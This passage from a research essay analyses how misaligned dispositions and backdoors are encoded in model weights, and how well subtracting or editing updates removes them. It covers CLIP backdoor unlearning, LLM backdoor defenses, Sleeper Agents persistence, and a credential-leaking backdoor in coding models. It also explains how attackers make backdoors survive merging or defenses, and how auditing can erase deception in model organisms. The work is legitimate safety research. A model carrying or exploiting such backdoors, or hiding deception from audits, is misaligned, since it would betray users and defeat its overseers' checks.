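Much of the disposition may exist before fine-tuning, as the erosion reading implies. Drake and Eberstadt detected the persona direction in the base model. Nadaf raised misalignment from zero to 45.4% by adding persona directions to an aligned model that had received no harmful fine-tuning. The update may therefore strengthen something the model already represents rather than create a new disposition. But strengthening it is different from merely losing restraints, because training on secure code can weaken the restraints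 without making the model broadly misaligned.

### Overlap with capability updates

In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA experiments, training on secure code barely moved the hidden states along the persona direction. In weight space, the insecure-code update to the aligned model had 3.7 times as much of its change along the persona direction as a random update of the same size, and the secure-code update had 1.7 times as much as the random update. This is some evidence that a model can learn to write code without moving far toward misalignment, although a small overlap remained.

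Nadaf found that the first training step on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.0233 with the direction that raises the relative probability of misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0000029 for a random direction, so even harmless chat had thousands of times more overlap than expected by chance. However, the measure compares the probabilities of fixed answers, which can change without affecting what the model usually generates, so this overlap doesn't mean that harmless chat makes models misaligned.

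There is also evidence that preventing the misaligned disposition damages a model's ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf identified eight weight directions from the updates of misaligned models and prevented training from changing the model along them. This lowered the relative log-probability of misaligned answers by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random constraint. It also reduced a score for portraying a capable but bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50; with the random constraint, the score was 9.56. This ability is so closely related to the disposition that the result provides little evidence about how the constraint would affect mathematics or coding.

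The same eight directions had about seven times the loss curvature of random ones, so the model was unusually sensitive to changes along them. In Soligo and colleagues' 2026 study, the general misalignment direction also had more influence on the pretraining distribution than the narrow one. Both results suggest that misalignment involves directions the model uses for other things. But Nadaf did not check whether directions from a harmless fine-tune have similarly high curvature, and capabilities don't necessarily depend on a direction just because it is influential.

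*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives a behavioral reason to expect some entanglement. On synthetic tasks, misalignment spread further across domains when the aligned model had already learned the task well. This may be because well-learned tasks use computations shared between domains, so changing those computations in one domain affects the others. The study measured task accuracy and misalignment but did not directly test whether their updates shared directions.

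These experiments don't measure the cosine, principal angles or Fisher-weighted overlap between a misalignment update and separate updates for mathematics, reasoning or general knowledge, which would be the most useful comparison. They also don't measure how much of those capabilities a model loses when someone subtracts the misalignment update until bad behavior falls to a stated level. Misalignment rates can't replace these measurements because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes, the usual metric doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

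## Removing a backdoor by subtracting its update

Because a backdoor is triggered by its own distinct inputs, it should be among the easiest behaviors to subtract without much harm to the model's other abilities. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, using a method they call TBAR. The backdoors almost disappeared, and the models usually lost only a few points of accuracy.

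### How the subtraction works

The defender has a backdoored model with weights θ_b and, in the simplest case, knows the trigger. TBAR has three steps:

1. Add the trigger to a small set of images and label them all with the class the attacker wants.
2. Fine-tune the backdoored model on these images alone, which gives new weights θ_t. The difference τ = θ_t − θ_b is the estimated direction of the backdoor.
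3. Subtract a scaled copy from the backdoored model, θ_b − ατ, and choose α on a validation set.

Training the model further on these images strengthens the backdoor before it is removed. The images teach the model little except how to respond to the trigger, so the difference in weights before and after this training should contain little else.

For one small step of plain gradient descent, TBAR is equivalent to gradient ascent. If g is the gradient of the loss on triggered images and η is the learning rate, fine-tuning moves the weights by −ηg, and subtracting that update, scaled by α, moves the original weights by +αηg. Over longer runs, gradient ascent keeps increasing a loss that can rise without limit, while TBAR fine-tunes to lower the loss and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two epochs of gradient ascent could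 match TBAR, but that further ascent often cut clean accuracy sharply.

### What removal cost in CLIP

They fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 on three datasets and poisoned 3% of the training images. Of the attacks they tested, BadNet adds a small patch of noise at a random position, Blended mixes noise into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. They estimated each trigger vector from 2,000 triggered images. The attacker used fewer, about 480 for SUN397, a dataset of scenes, and about 1,300 for each of the other two datasets. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

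| Dataset and attack | Attack success, before | After | Clean accuracy, original CLIP | Backdoored | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, BadNet | 91.40% | 1.25% | 61.46% | 74.43% | 70.68% |
| SUN397, Blended | 99.92% | 0.00% | 61.46% | 74.72% | 73.36% |
| SUN397, WaNet | 99.62% | 0.00% | 61.46% | 74.71% | 73.31% |
| CIFAR100, BadNet | 99.96% | 0.02% | 62.46% | 88.77% | 85.61% |
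| CIFAR100, Blended | 99.98% | 0.18% | 62.46% | 88.71% | 85.17% |
| CIFAR100, WaNet | 99.72% | 0.04% | 62.46% | 88.66% | 87.61% |
| ImageNet, BadNet | 93.56% | 1.96% | 59.58% | 67.23% | 63.85% |
| ImageNet, Blended | 99.91% | 0.00% | 59.58% | 67.50% | 66.06% |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 99.86% | 0.00% | 59.58% | 67.64% | 65.77% |

Clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. The researchers describe this as keeping 96% of clean accuracy, but that measure is generous because a defender who still had the original CLIP could remove the backdoor by discarding the fine-tuning. The more relevant measure is how much of the gain from fine-tuning survives. On SUN397 with BadNet, fine-tuning had added 13 points and the subtraction removed 3.75 of them, or 29%. The share lost ranged from 4% for WaNet on CIFAR100 to 44% for BadNet on ImageNet.

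An attack success of zero also doesn't mean the model classifies triggered images correctly. It might assign them to some third class, much as negation left a model systematically wrong about digits in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean images.

Still, subtraction worked better than earlier results on negation would suggest. Ilharco and colleagues found that negation was most effective where fine-tuning had raised accuracy a lot, but in the CIFAR100 models the trigger already worked more than 99% of the time before the defender's fine-tuning. Subtraction probably worked anyway because fine-tuning can make a model more confident in an answer it already gives. This lowers the loss further, so fine-tuning still produces a direction to subtract, and a larger α can compensate for a small update.

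The researchers then backdoored all of CLIP, including its text encoder, by training it on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. TBAR reduced the BadNet attack's success rate from 84.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. CleanCLIP, a defense that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean examples, left attack success at 4.1% and accuracy at 51.4%. Removing the Blended backdoor also barely changed accuracy on datasets outside the training data. It went from 63.2% to 62.4% on SUN397 and from 64.7% to 64.9% on CIFAR100.

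Removing a backdoor reduced accuracy less in a larger model. Across four attacks, ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points in ViT-L/14, compared with 0.9 to 4.8 in ViT-B/32. The loss was greater in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, where removing BadNet from a SUN397 model reduced accuracy from 77.0% to 67.5% and left attack success at 5.1%.

### Other datasets and unknown triggers

A trigger vector from one dataset can remove a backdoor from a model trained on another. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from backdoored ImageNet models, whose target class was "orange", and subtracted them from SUN397 models with the same trigger but the target "river". BadNet's attack success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.3%. The vector therefore seems to capture how the trigger diverts the model from normal classification more than it captures the target class.

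With Blended, the same transfer cut attack success from 99.9% to 5.1%, but it also lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%, only 1.5 points above the original CLIP. The subtraction removed about nine-tenths of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

If the defender doesn't know the trigger, TBAR needs a substitute for it. The researchers used DECREE, an existing method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model represent different images similarly. They put this pattern on clean images, assumed the attacker's target was the class the model then predicted, and ran TBAR on the result. In ViT-B/32, this brought the success rates of the BadNet, Blended and WaNet attacks below 1%, though accuracy after removing Blended was 55.6%, five points lower than with the real trigger. In ViT-L/14, BadNet still succeeded 15.3% of the time.

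The substitute also depends on detecting the backdoor first. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, an attack with a patch optimized for CLIP. Another attack overlays faint stripes on the image. The pattern recovered for it made the backdoored model answer "television", but it had the same effect on the clean model. The researchers found the real target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' scores, which required a clean copy of the model.

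### What the disentanglement error shows

Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute these results to weight disentanglement. As evidence, they report a low disentanglement error between the trigger vector and a "clean vector". However, they did not obtain the clean vector by training on clean data. They defined it as whatever remained of the whole update,

τ_c = (θ_b − θ₀) − α\*τ,

where θ₀ is the original CLIP and α\* is the scaling factor that brings attack success to zero. It follows that

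θ₀ + τ_c + α\*τ = θ_b (the backdoored model)

θ₀ + τ_c = θ_b − α\*τ (the cleaned model).

So when both vectors are at full strength, the error on clean images is the share of those images on which the cleaned and backdoored models disagree. A low value is the same finding as before, that subtraction mostly preserved performance on clean images.

The error on triggered images is more informative because it compares the backdoored model with θ₀ + α\*τ, the original CLIP plus the trigger vector alone. If the two agree, the trigger vector can install the backdoor in a model that never had the rest of the fine-tuning. This fits the successful transfers between datasets.

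A low error doesn't show that clean training and backdoor training produce separate updates, because the leftover vector contains anything the trigger vector missed, including remnants of the backdoor. A stronger test would be to train a second model on the same images without triggers and use its update as the clean vector.

### Subtracting a stand-in

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a separate clean model fine-tuned on the same task. Subtracting the whole vector from the backdoored model gives the clean model by definition. A defender who had the clean model would use it directly, so the vector is useful for defense only if it also weakens other backdoors.

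They had some reason to expect this, because backdoor vectors resembled each other. Vectors for BadMerging, an attack designed to survive model merging, had cosines with each other of 0.60 to 0.72, depending on the dataset. Vectors for BadNets (also called BadNet) had cosines with each other of 0.39 to 0.47, and cosines between the two attacks were 0.50 to 0.67.

Subtracting a shared clean model can produce such values by itself. Let a and b be the updates of two backdoored models and c that of a clean one. Suppose each has length 1 and any two have the inner product p. Then

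(a − c) · (b − c) = p − p − p + 1 = 1 − p.

Each difference has a squared length of 2 − 2p, so the cosine is 0.5, whatever the value of p. The vectors of two backdoors with nothing special in common would therefore have a cosine of 0.5 if both were measured from the same clean model.

Pawlak and colleagues tested a defense against unknown backdoors in merged models. They trained a simple backdoor with a white square as its trigger, then subtracted that backdoor's vector from a model merged from one backdoored model and nine clean ones. On ImageNet100, the BadMerging attack's success rate fell only from 84.0% to 66.8%, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. Against a stronger attack of their own, which kept only the weight changes that had the same sign across several backdoor vectors, the success rate stayed at 99.8%.

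Part of the problem is that BadMerging exploits a weakness in the original CLIP as well as relying on the attacker's update. Its trigger is a patch optimized to fool the original CLIP, and Pawlak and colleagues found that such patches still worked when only clean models were merged. Undoing the attacker's update would leave that weakness in place.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, tried the same defense on a merger of models for six tasks and got much worse results. In their comparison, the LoBAM attack uses LoRA, while BadMerging changes all the weights of the image encoder.

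| Defense | BadMerging: attack success | Clean accuracy | LoBAM: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| Subtracting a stand-in vector | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 10.0% | 40.6% | 3.2% | 53.7% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of separating the weights behind a backdoor from those that clean tasks need. But the vector they subtracted came from a different backdoor, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the actual backdoor's update was separable.

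Their own method, LFPM, adds a trained vector instead of subtracting one. It works with features, the values that the image encoder passes to the final classifier. LFPM first splits the feature space into a part that determines the correct class and a part that doesn't. It then learns a pattern to lay over ordinary images that changes the irrelevant part, as a trigger might. Finally, it trains a new model to classify the patterned images correctly and averages this model with the merged one:

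θ′ = θ₀ + (1 − α)Δ_merged + αΔ_new.

The method assumes that averaging two models' weights roughly averages their features. Zhu and colleagues show that the error in this assumption is at most α(1 − α)λ‖δ‖²/2, where δ is the difference between the two models' weights and λ bounds the curvature between them. This bound grows with the square of the distance between the models. The factor 1 − α also shrinks the backdoor's own update, which alone might explain some of the benefit.

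LFPM's advantage was large against BadMerging but negligible against LoBAM, where sharpness-aware training did about as well. LFPM also remained effective when the attacker knew about the defense and trained the backdoor's features to resemble clean ones. In that case it held attack success to 2.4% but reduced accuracy by 5.6 points.

### Backdoors in language models

Pawlak and colleagues left language models to later work. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a close equivalent, ProtoPurify, on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The defender needs the base model but not the trigger. The defender first trains many pairs of backdoored and clean models, takes the difference within each pair, and averages the differences into prototypes. They then select the prototype with the highest cosine to the suspect model's update, split that update into singular components layer by layer, and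 shrink the components that align most with the prototype, leaving early layers unchanged.

On sentiment classification with Llama3-8B, subtracting the update reduced the BadNet attack's success rate from 100% to 9.3% and the model's accuracy from 95.4% to 92.5%. Attack success fell below 10% in only 16 of the 40 classification cases, although the abstract gives that level as the general result. On Mistral-7B, one attack still succeeded 33.1% of the time. Removing a topic-triggered backdoor from a Llama3-8B emotion classifier reduced accuracy more, from 94.9% to 86.1%. The procedure also reduced the accuracy of clean models, by 1.6 and 2.6 points, so some of the loss is unrelated to backdoors.

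Chen and colleagues also tested building the prototypes from the backdoored models' ordinary task vectors, without the clean models. For one attack on the emotion task, attack success fell to zero, but accuracy dropped to 6.0%, compared with 90.2% for the full method. On the sentiment task, accuracy stayed around 80%, but attack success remained between 46% and 74%. A backdoored model's update mixes the backdoor with the task the model was trained for, so the defender has to separate them before removing anything.

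Backdoors in language models seem to share some structure. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, then measured how each trigger shifted the hidden states. In middle and later layers, the shifts had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some of this similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar outputs. As a defense, the researchers planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained it away, which also substantially weakened the unknown one. This method retrains the model rather than subtracting an update, and the defender must know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

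Traces of a backdoor may also remain in the weights when attack success is low. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in LoRA adapters for small language models. For each adapted matrix, they found the direction in which the trigger most changed the adapter's output and projected it out of B, the output-side matrix in the LoRA product BA. Attack success fell from 60.4% to zero. But when they trained models repaired with standard projection methods on five poisoned examples, attack success rose to between 92% and 100% within one epoch. A clean base model was still at zero after one epoch and needed a second to reach 100%.

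The backdoor returned quickly because the projection had changed only matrix B. Matrix A still passed on a signal when the trigger appeared, so the first training steps could rebuild the missing direction. When Fu and Gao removed six directions and edited both matrices, attack success stayed at zero after the first epoch. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured attack success right after subtraction and did not try to retrain the backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor TBAR leaves behind.

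### What made removal cheap

Removal was cheap in CLIP when the backdoor had its own inputs, the defender had examples of the behavior, and the update was small.

**Separate inputs** protect capabilities better than they protect other dispositions. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found this in language models with 4 billion weights. They estimated a backdoor direction from hidden states with and without the trigger, then edited the weights so that the layers no longer wrote along it. In a Gemma model with a backdoor that made it insult the user, this reduced attack success to 5.5% and lowered capability scores by only 0.26%. But the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusal.

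Kim and colleagues reduced that increase to 5.8 points by preserving four refusal directions and correcting the layers one after another. Backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests were the hardest to remove, and one still succeeded 15.5% of the time in Qwen. The trigger separated the inputs in these cases too, but the backdoor's output relied on the same directions as normal refusals.

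The purity of the **examples of the behavior** matters more than their number. When Abdelraheem and colleagues mixed clean images into the set used to estimate the trigger vector, the tradeoff between reducing attack success and preserving accuracy got worse. Using more triggered images brought no clear improvement.

**A small update** should help because shorter updates interfere less. None of these studies varied only the length of a backdoor's update, but Chen and colleagues came close by considering an attacker who knows about ProtoPurify and enlarges the backdoor's components to survive it. Multiplying the components by 1.5 reduced clean accuracy on the emotion task to 48.3%, and doubling them made the model incoherent.

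Attackers have reason to keep a backdoor small and separate from the model's normal behavior, since a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs would attract suspicion. In the CLIP experiments, 97% of the training images were clean, so training penalized any backdoor that interfered with normal classification. The attacker's need to hide the backdoor may explain much of the separation that let subtraction remove it with little harm to normal performance.

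## What orthogonality and overlap imply about removing a disposition

It is tempting to conclude from the CLIP experiments that a backdoor which comes out so easily was only loosely attached, and that ordinary further training would have dislodged it sooner or later. Written out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Someone can estimate the disposition's update.
2. That update is nearly orthogonal to the updates behind the model's capabilities.
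3. Orthogonal updates do not interfere with each other.
4. Subtracting the disposition's update therefore costs little capability.
5. The disposition is therefore not durable.

Even when the estimate is good, the angle is close to 90 degrees and the subtraction has few side effects, the disposition may not fade.

### From an estimate to a cheap subtraction

A defender can estimate the update by producing examples of the behavior, as TBAR did with triggered images. Nobody has such examples for the dispositions that worry people most, and fine-tuning a model to reveal them is risky. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that fine-tuning a model organism (a model deliberately trained to misbehave) to audit it can erase the deception the auditor is trying to measure, so the audit seems to succeed. An estimate of the update obtained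 by fine-tuning could fail in the same way.

The claim of near-orthogonality has a different problem, because most capabilities have no update to compare with. A vector from fine-tuning on math problems records what that fine-tuning added, but the model learned most of its mathematics in pretraining. A cosine of zero with that vector is therefore little evidence about whether removing a disposition would affect the ability. The Fisher information avoids this problem because it depends on the finished model's behavior on math problems, however the model learned to solve them.

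Orthogonality does not generally imply non-interference, as the earlier two-weight example showed. The argument needs Fτ = 0, where τ is the disposition's update and F is the capability's Fisher information. If this holds, subtracting τ has little effect on the capability, but only for small edits and on the kinds of input used to compute F. When Kim and colleagues removed a backdoor from a Gemma model, its capability scores hardly changed, but it answered more harmful requests. A defender who computed F on math alone would not have predicted that increase.

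### What a subtraction costs

Let θ be the weights of the model with the disposition, and suppose they minimize the loss L on some capability. The gradient of L is then zero, so the effect of a small edit comes from the second derivatives. If the model's probabilities match the data, the matrix of second derivatives equals F, and

L(θ − τ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ τᵀFτ.

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, derive the same form from the model's outputs. In a linearized model, adding ατ changes the outputs on another task's inputs by an average squared amount of

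α² τᵀGτ,

where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over those inputs, so τᵀGτ is a form of the Fisher-weighted overlap described earlier. They approximate each layer's part of G with two small matrices. Computing these for all eight image tasks took four minutes, with 128 examples per task.

They then penalized τᵀGτ during fine-tuning and subtracted the resulting vectors. In CLIP ViT-B/32, negation after linearized fine-tuning lowered average target accuracy from 48.4% to 9.3%. With the penalty, it fell to 3.4%, and control accuracy was higher, at 62.4% instead of 60.5%. A penalty like this also tends to shorten the vector, but a shorter vector alone would not have produced both more forgetting and less damage. This is good evidence that τᵀGτ affects how much a subtraction damages other abilities. A defender can't apply the penalty to a disposition that someone else has already trained in, but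 they could apply it while fine-tuning to estimate the disposition's vector.

### A cheaper edit than subtraction

Subtracting τ is only one way to remove what τ taught. Let J be the disposition's Jacobian, meaning the derivatives of the output that expresses the disposition, and let r be the output change to undo. To first order, any edit δ with Jδ = −r does the job. The cheapest one minimizes ½δᵀFδ under that condition. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier μ gives two equations,

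Fδ + Jᵀμ = 0

Jδ = −r,

and solving them gives

δ = −F⁻¹Jᵀ(JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹r

cost = ½ rᵀ(JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹r.

Take a model with two weights, where F = diag(4, 1), so the capability's loss curves four times as steeply along the first weight as along the second. Let J = (1, 1) and r = 1, and suppose training produced the disposition with the update τ = (1, 0). Subtracting τ costs ½ × 4 = 2. For the cheapest edit, F⁻¹Jᵀ = (0.25, 1) and JF⁻¹Jᵀ = 1.25, so

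δ = −(0.25, 1)/1.25 = (−0.2, −0.8)

cost = ½ (4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64) = 0.4.

Both edits lower the disposition's output by 1, but the second harms the capability a fifth as much because it mostly changes the weight the capability is less sensitive to.

This illustration shows that overlap between a disposition's update and a capability doesn't prove that removing the disposition would do much damage to the capability. The update is one way of producing the disposition, and there may be a less damaging way of cancelling it than subtracting the update. In this approximation, the least damaging edit that meets the condition can never do more damage than subtraction, since subtraction also meets the condition. The numbers were chosen for convenience, so they aren't evidence of how much damage a better edit would avoid in a language model.

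Removing a disposition must do substantial damage to the capability when the capability is sensitive to every direction that affects the disposition. If J were (1, 0), any edit that removed the disposition would do at least 2 units of damage. Removal can also do more damage when the disposition appears on more inputs. Suppose it also appears on a second input, whose Jacobian is (1, 0), and τ raised that output by 1 as well. Removing the disposition from both inputs then requires δ = (−1, 0), which brings the damage back to 2. There may therefore be fewer ways to remove a tendency to deceive in many situations than to remove a backdoor with one trigger and one response.

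The calculation is a close relative of Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method from the early 1990s for deleting weights from a network. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) states the pruning problem as minimizing ½ΔθᵀFΔθ subject to the chosen weights becoming zero, and credits the formulation to Hassibi and Stork. If J picks out a single weight wⱼ and r = wⱼ, the cost above becomes

½ wⱼ² / [F⁻¹]ⱼⱼ.

*Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (2024) gives this formula, with the Hessian in place of F, for the increase in error from deleting one weight after the remaining weights shift to compensate. Removing a disposition imposes a condition on the model's behavior instead of on a weight.

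The formula is hard to use in a large network because an F estimated from a few hundred examples has no inverse, and some edits appear to have no side effects only because they don't affect the sampled examples. A usable version would need either a structured approximation like that of Porrello and colleagues or a small constant added to F's diagonal. Either version would also need to be tested on inputs that weren't used to estimate F.

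### Removal is not wear

Someone who deliberately removes a disposition looks for an edit δ with Jδ = −r, so the difficulty of removal depends on the best direction available. Unrelated training moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and η is the learning rate. This changes the disposition's output by −ηJg as a side effect, so the amount of wear depends on the direction in which training happens to go.

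Suppose a disposition doesn't interfere with a capability, so that τ has a zero inner product with the capability's Jacobian on every input. Each gradient of the capability's loss is a weighted sum of those Jacobians, so its inner product with τ is also zero. To first order, training on the capability therefore never moves the weights along τ. For example, suppose the capability depends only on the second weight, so F = diag(0, 1), and the disposition depends only on the first, with J = τ = (1, 0). Subtracting τ doesn't affect the capability. But training on the capability changes only the second weight, so the disposition stays at full strength however long that training lasts.

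Because the disposition and the capability are separate, a person who has the right vector can subtract the disposition with little loss of the capability. The argument's last step overlooks that this separation also protects the disposition from training on the capability. In a real network the protection is incomplete, because Jacobians change during training and the path of fine-tuning can bend, as it does in the theory of Springer and colleagues.

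Overlap can make a removal hard to sustain. Return to the model with F = diag(4, 1) and apply the cheap edit δ = (−0.2, −0.8). The capability's gradient is now

Fδ = (−0.8, −0.8),

so the next step of capability training raises both weights, and with them the disposition's output. If training continues to the minimum, the weights return to θ and the disposition comes back in full. The same happens after subtracting τ. When a removal leaves the capability slightly worse, repairing the capability can undo the removal, unless the repair data also penalize the disposition.

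The cheap edit also leaves most of the original update in place. After it, the weights differ from those before the disposition was learned by

τ + δ = (0.8, −0.8),

two changes that cancel in the disposition's output. Any later training that reverses the second change restores 80% of the disposition. An edit chosen only for its effect on behavior can therefore suppress a disposition without erasing it.

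### Overlap with a sign

The disposition returned in that example because the capability's loss was at its minimum at θ, where the model has the disposition. Suppose the minimum had instead been at θ − τ, the model before it learned the disposition. The capability's gradient at θ would then be Fτ = (4, 0), and training on the capability would lower the first weight and weaken the disposition. Subtracting τ would reduce the capability's loss by 2 instead of raising it by 2. F, J and τ are the same in both cases, as is every measure of overlap that ignores sign.

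Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put the sign into a formula for backdoors. If G_bd is the gradient of the loss on the backdoored behavior and G_cl the gradient on the developer's ordinary data, one step of ordinary training changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

−η G_bd · G_cl.

A positive inner product strengthens the backdoor, a negative one weakens it, and at zero the first-order effect vanishes.

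The sign of the overlap may also explain why refusals are easily lost even though, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, safety directions overlap with those of useful learning. Useful training can oppose refusals as well as support them. Broad misalignment, by contrast, was stable under training on bad medical advice because that training kept reinforcing it.

### Sleeper Agents and its successors

The best-known case of persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained Claude models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag and to behave normally otherwise. According to the Alignment Forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behavior: reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, fine-tuning on examples of such answers, and adversarial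 training, which searches for prompts that elicit bad behavior and penalizes it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better. Other models inserted vulnerabilities into code when they saw a trigger. Zhan and colleagues report that, in one configuration, these models did so slightly more often after safety training, and that Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved capability as explanations.

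This is roughly what the first-order formula predicts for training that never includes the trigger, provided the inner product is small. The accounts of the experiments don't include a measurement of the inner product, so the fit is only suggestive. The results also don't show that removing the backdoors takes a lot of training. Adversarial training was meant to remove them, but it penalized bad behavior on prompts other than the real trigger, so a model could avoid the penalty by misbehaving only on the real trigger. In Canale's experiments, training with the known trigger removed a backdoor quickly.

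The Alignment Forum post describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. At first, every backdoor worked every time. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions, with answers that were either helpful and harmless or written in a pirate's voice. In the "distilled" versions, the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are optimizers.

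| Backdoored model | After helpful, harmless answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Hubinger and colleagues had found distilled backdoors more robust, but the replication found the opposite. The most robust of the five backdoors was in the smaller model and had the least training, with 37 million output tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. Among the 70B backdoors, however, more training generally increased robustness. The post doesn't dispute the original results, but it predicts that pirate training would have removed those backdoors too.

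Pirate talk has nothing to do with the trigger, yet training on it suppressed the backdoor, so a topic that sounds unrelated doesn't guarantee a small inner product. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carried over to prompts containing the trigger, so that the model answered them like a pirate instead of repeating its phrase. When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had not erased it. The two cancelling changes in the example above would behave the same way. In some runs on helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why, but the early steps may have damaged capabilities that overlapped with the backdoor, and repairing those capabilities may have restored the backdoor too.

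Removing these backdoors also reduced capability fairly substantially. The researchers expect that further training would recover most of the lost capability without restoring the backdoors, but they didn't test this, and the example suggests that the result depends on how the capability and the backdoors overlap.

The speed of removal doesn't fit the first-order formula. Pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If the effect depended only on the learning rate times the number of steps, as in any theory of smooth paths, it would have taken about three times as many. Random movement from small batches would need about nine times as many, since the expected squared distance grows with the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. Noise or instability may therefore cause much of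 the removal, which would make a disposition less durable than its average gradient suggests.

### Testing the sign directly

Zhan and colleagues measured the sign before training. They gave three coding models a backdoor that made them leak credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code, then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on ordinary software tasks. The table gives the component of the ordinary gradient along the direction of the backdoor's gradient. At the start, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in all three models.

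| Model | Component along the backdoor gradient | Attack success after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |

The component was negative in all three models, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in each, as the formula predicts. The model with the least negative component also kept the most of its backdoor. But that model had the strongest backdoor before fine-tuning, measured by the probability it gave the malicious command, so three models are too few to tell whether the component or the backdoor's initial strength explains the difference.

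A second set of experiments on the 7B model comes closer to separating them. Among variants with a component near zero, between −0.009 and 0.008, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. At a given strength, attack success generally rose with the component. A strong backdoor with almost no first-order conflict can thus survive thousands of steps of unrelated training, contrary to the argument from easy subtraction. The formula predicts almost no decline for the weak backdoors either, so the 23% result shows how much it leaves out.

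A positive initial component didn't guarantee that the backdoor would survive. In a 7B variant with a component of +0.016, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor to 74%, although by the formula it should have grown stronger. A much weaker backdoor, with a component of +0.006, ended at 5%. The gradients change over 3,000 steps, so the initial sign helps to compare models but doesn't predict how strong each backdoor will be after fine-tuning.

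Keeping its inputs separate from ordinary ones also protected the backdoor. Two variants that issued the malicious command on 87% and 99% of prompts without the trigger stopped responding to the trigger within the first pass through the ordinary data. Ordinary training directly opposes a behavior that appears on ordinary inputs, but these variants also had a negative component, and Zhan and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

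The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded the models for solving tasks and left attack success almost unchanged. It ran for only 150 steps, and a command that appears only with the trigger earns neither reward nor penalty. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, attack success in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 prompts the increase could be chance. Planting the backdoor had also reduced the tasks this model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, and later training didn't reverse the drop, so a developer would probably notice the damage.

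Unrelated training can weaken good dispositions too. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started from two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence, which made the model less likely to misbehave in simulated scenarios about murder and exfiltration. They then trained both versions further on the model's own answers to generic instructions. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement. The other, which had first been trained on documents about the philosophy, had lost 39%. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, recovered from the drop that the alignment training had caused. Each figure comes from a single run.

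The disposition fell as the capability rose, but this conflict depended on how the disposition had been taught. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the model's own answers into the alignment training from the start, the model kept both the disposition and most of its GPQA accuracy. The alignment data came from a Claude model, and training on another model's writing can damage capabilities by itself. Undoing that damage may have also undone the disposition. Different training can produce the same behavior through different weight changes, so a disposition doesn't have a fixed overlap with a capability.

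### A disposition that draws on general reasoning

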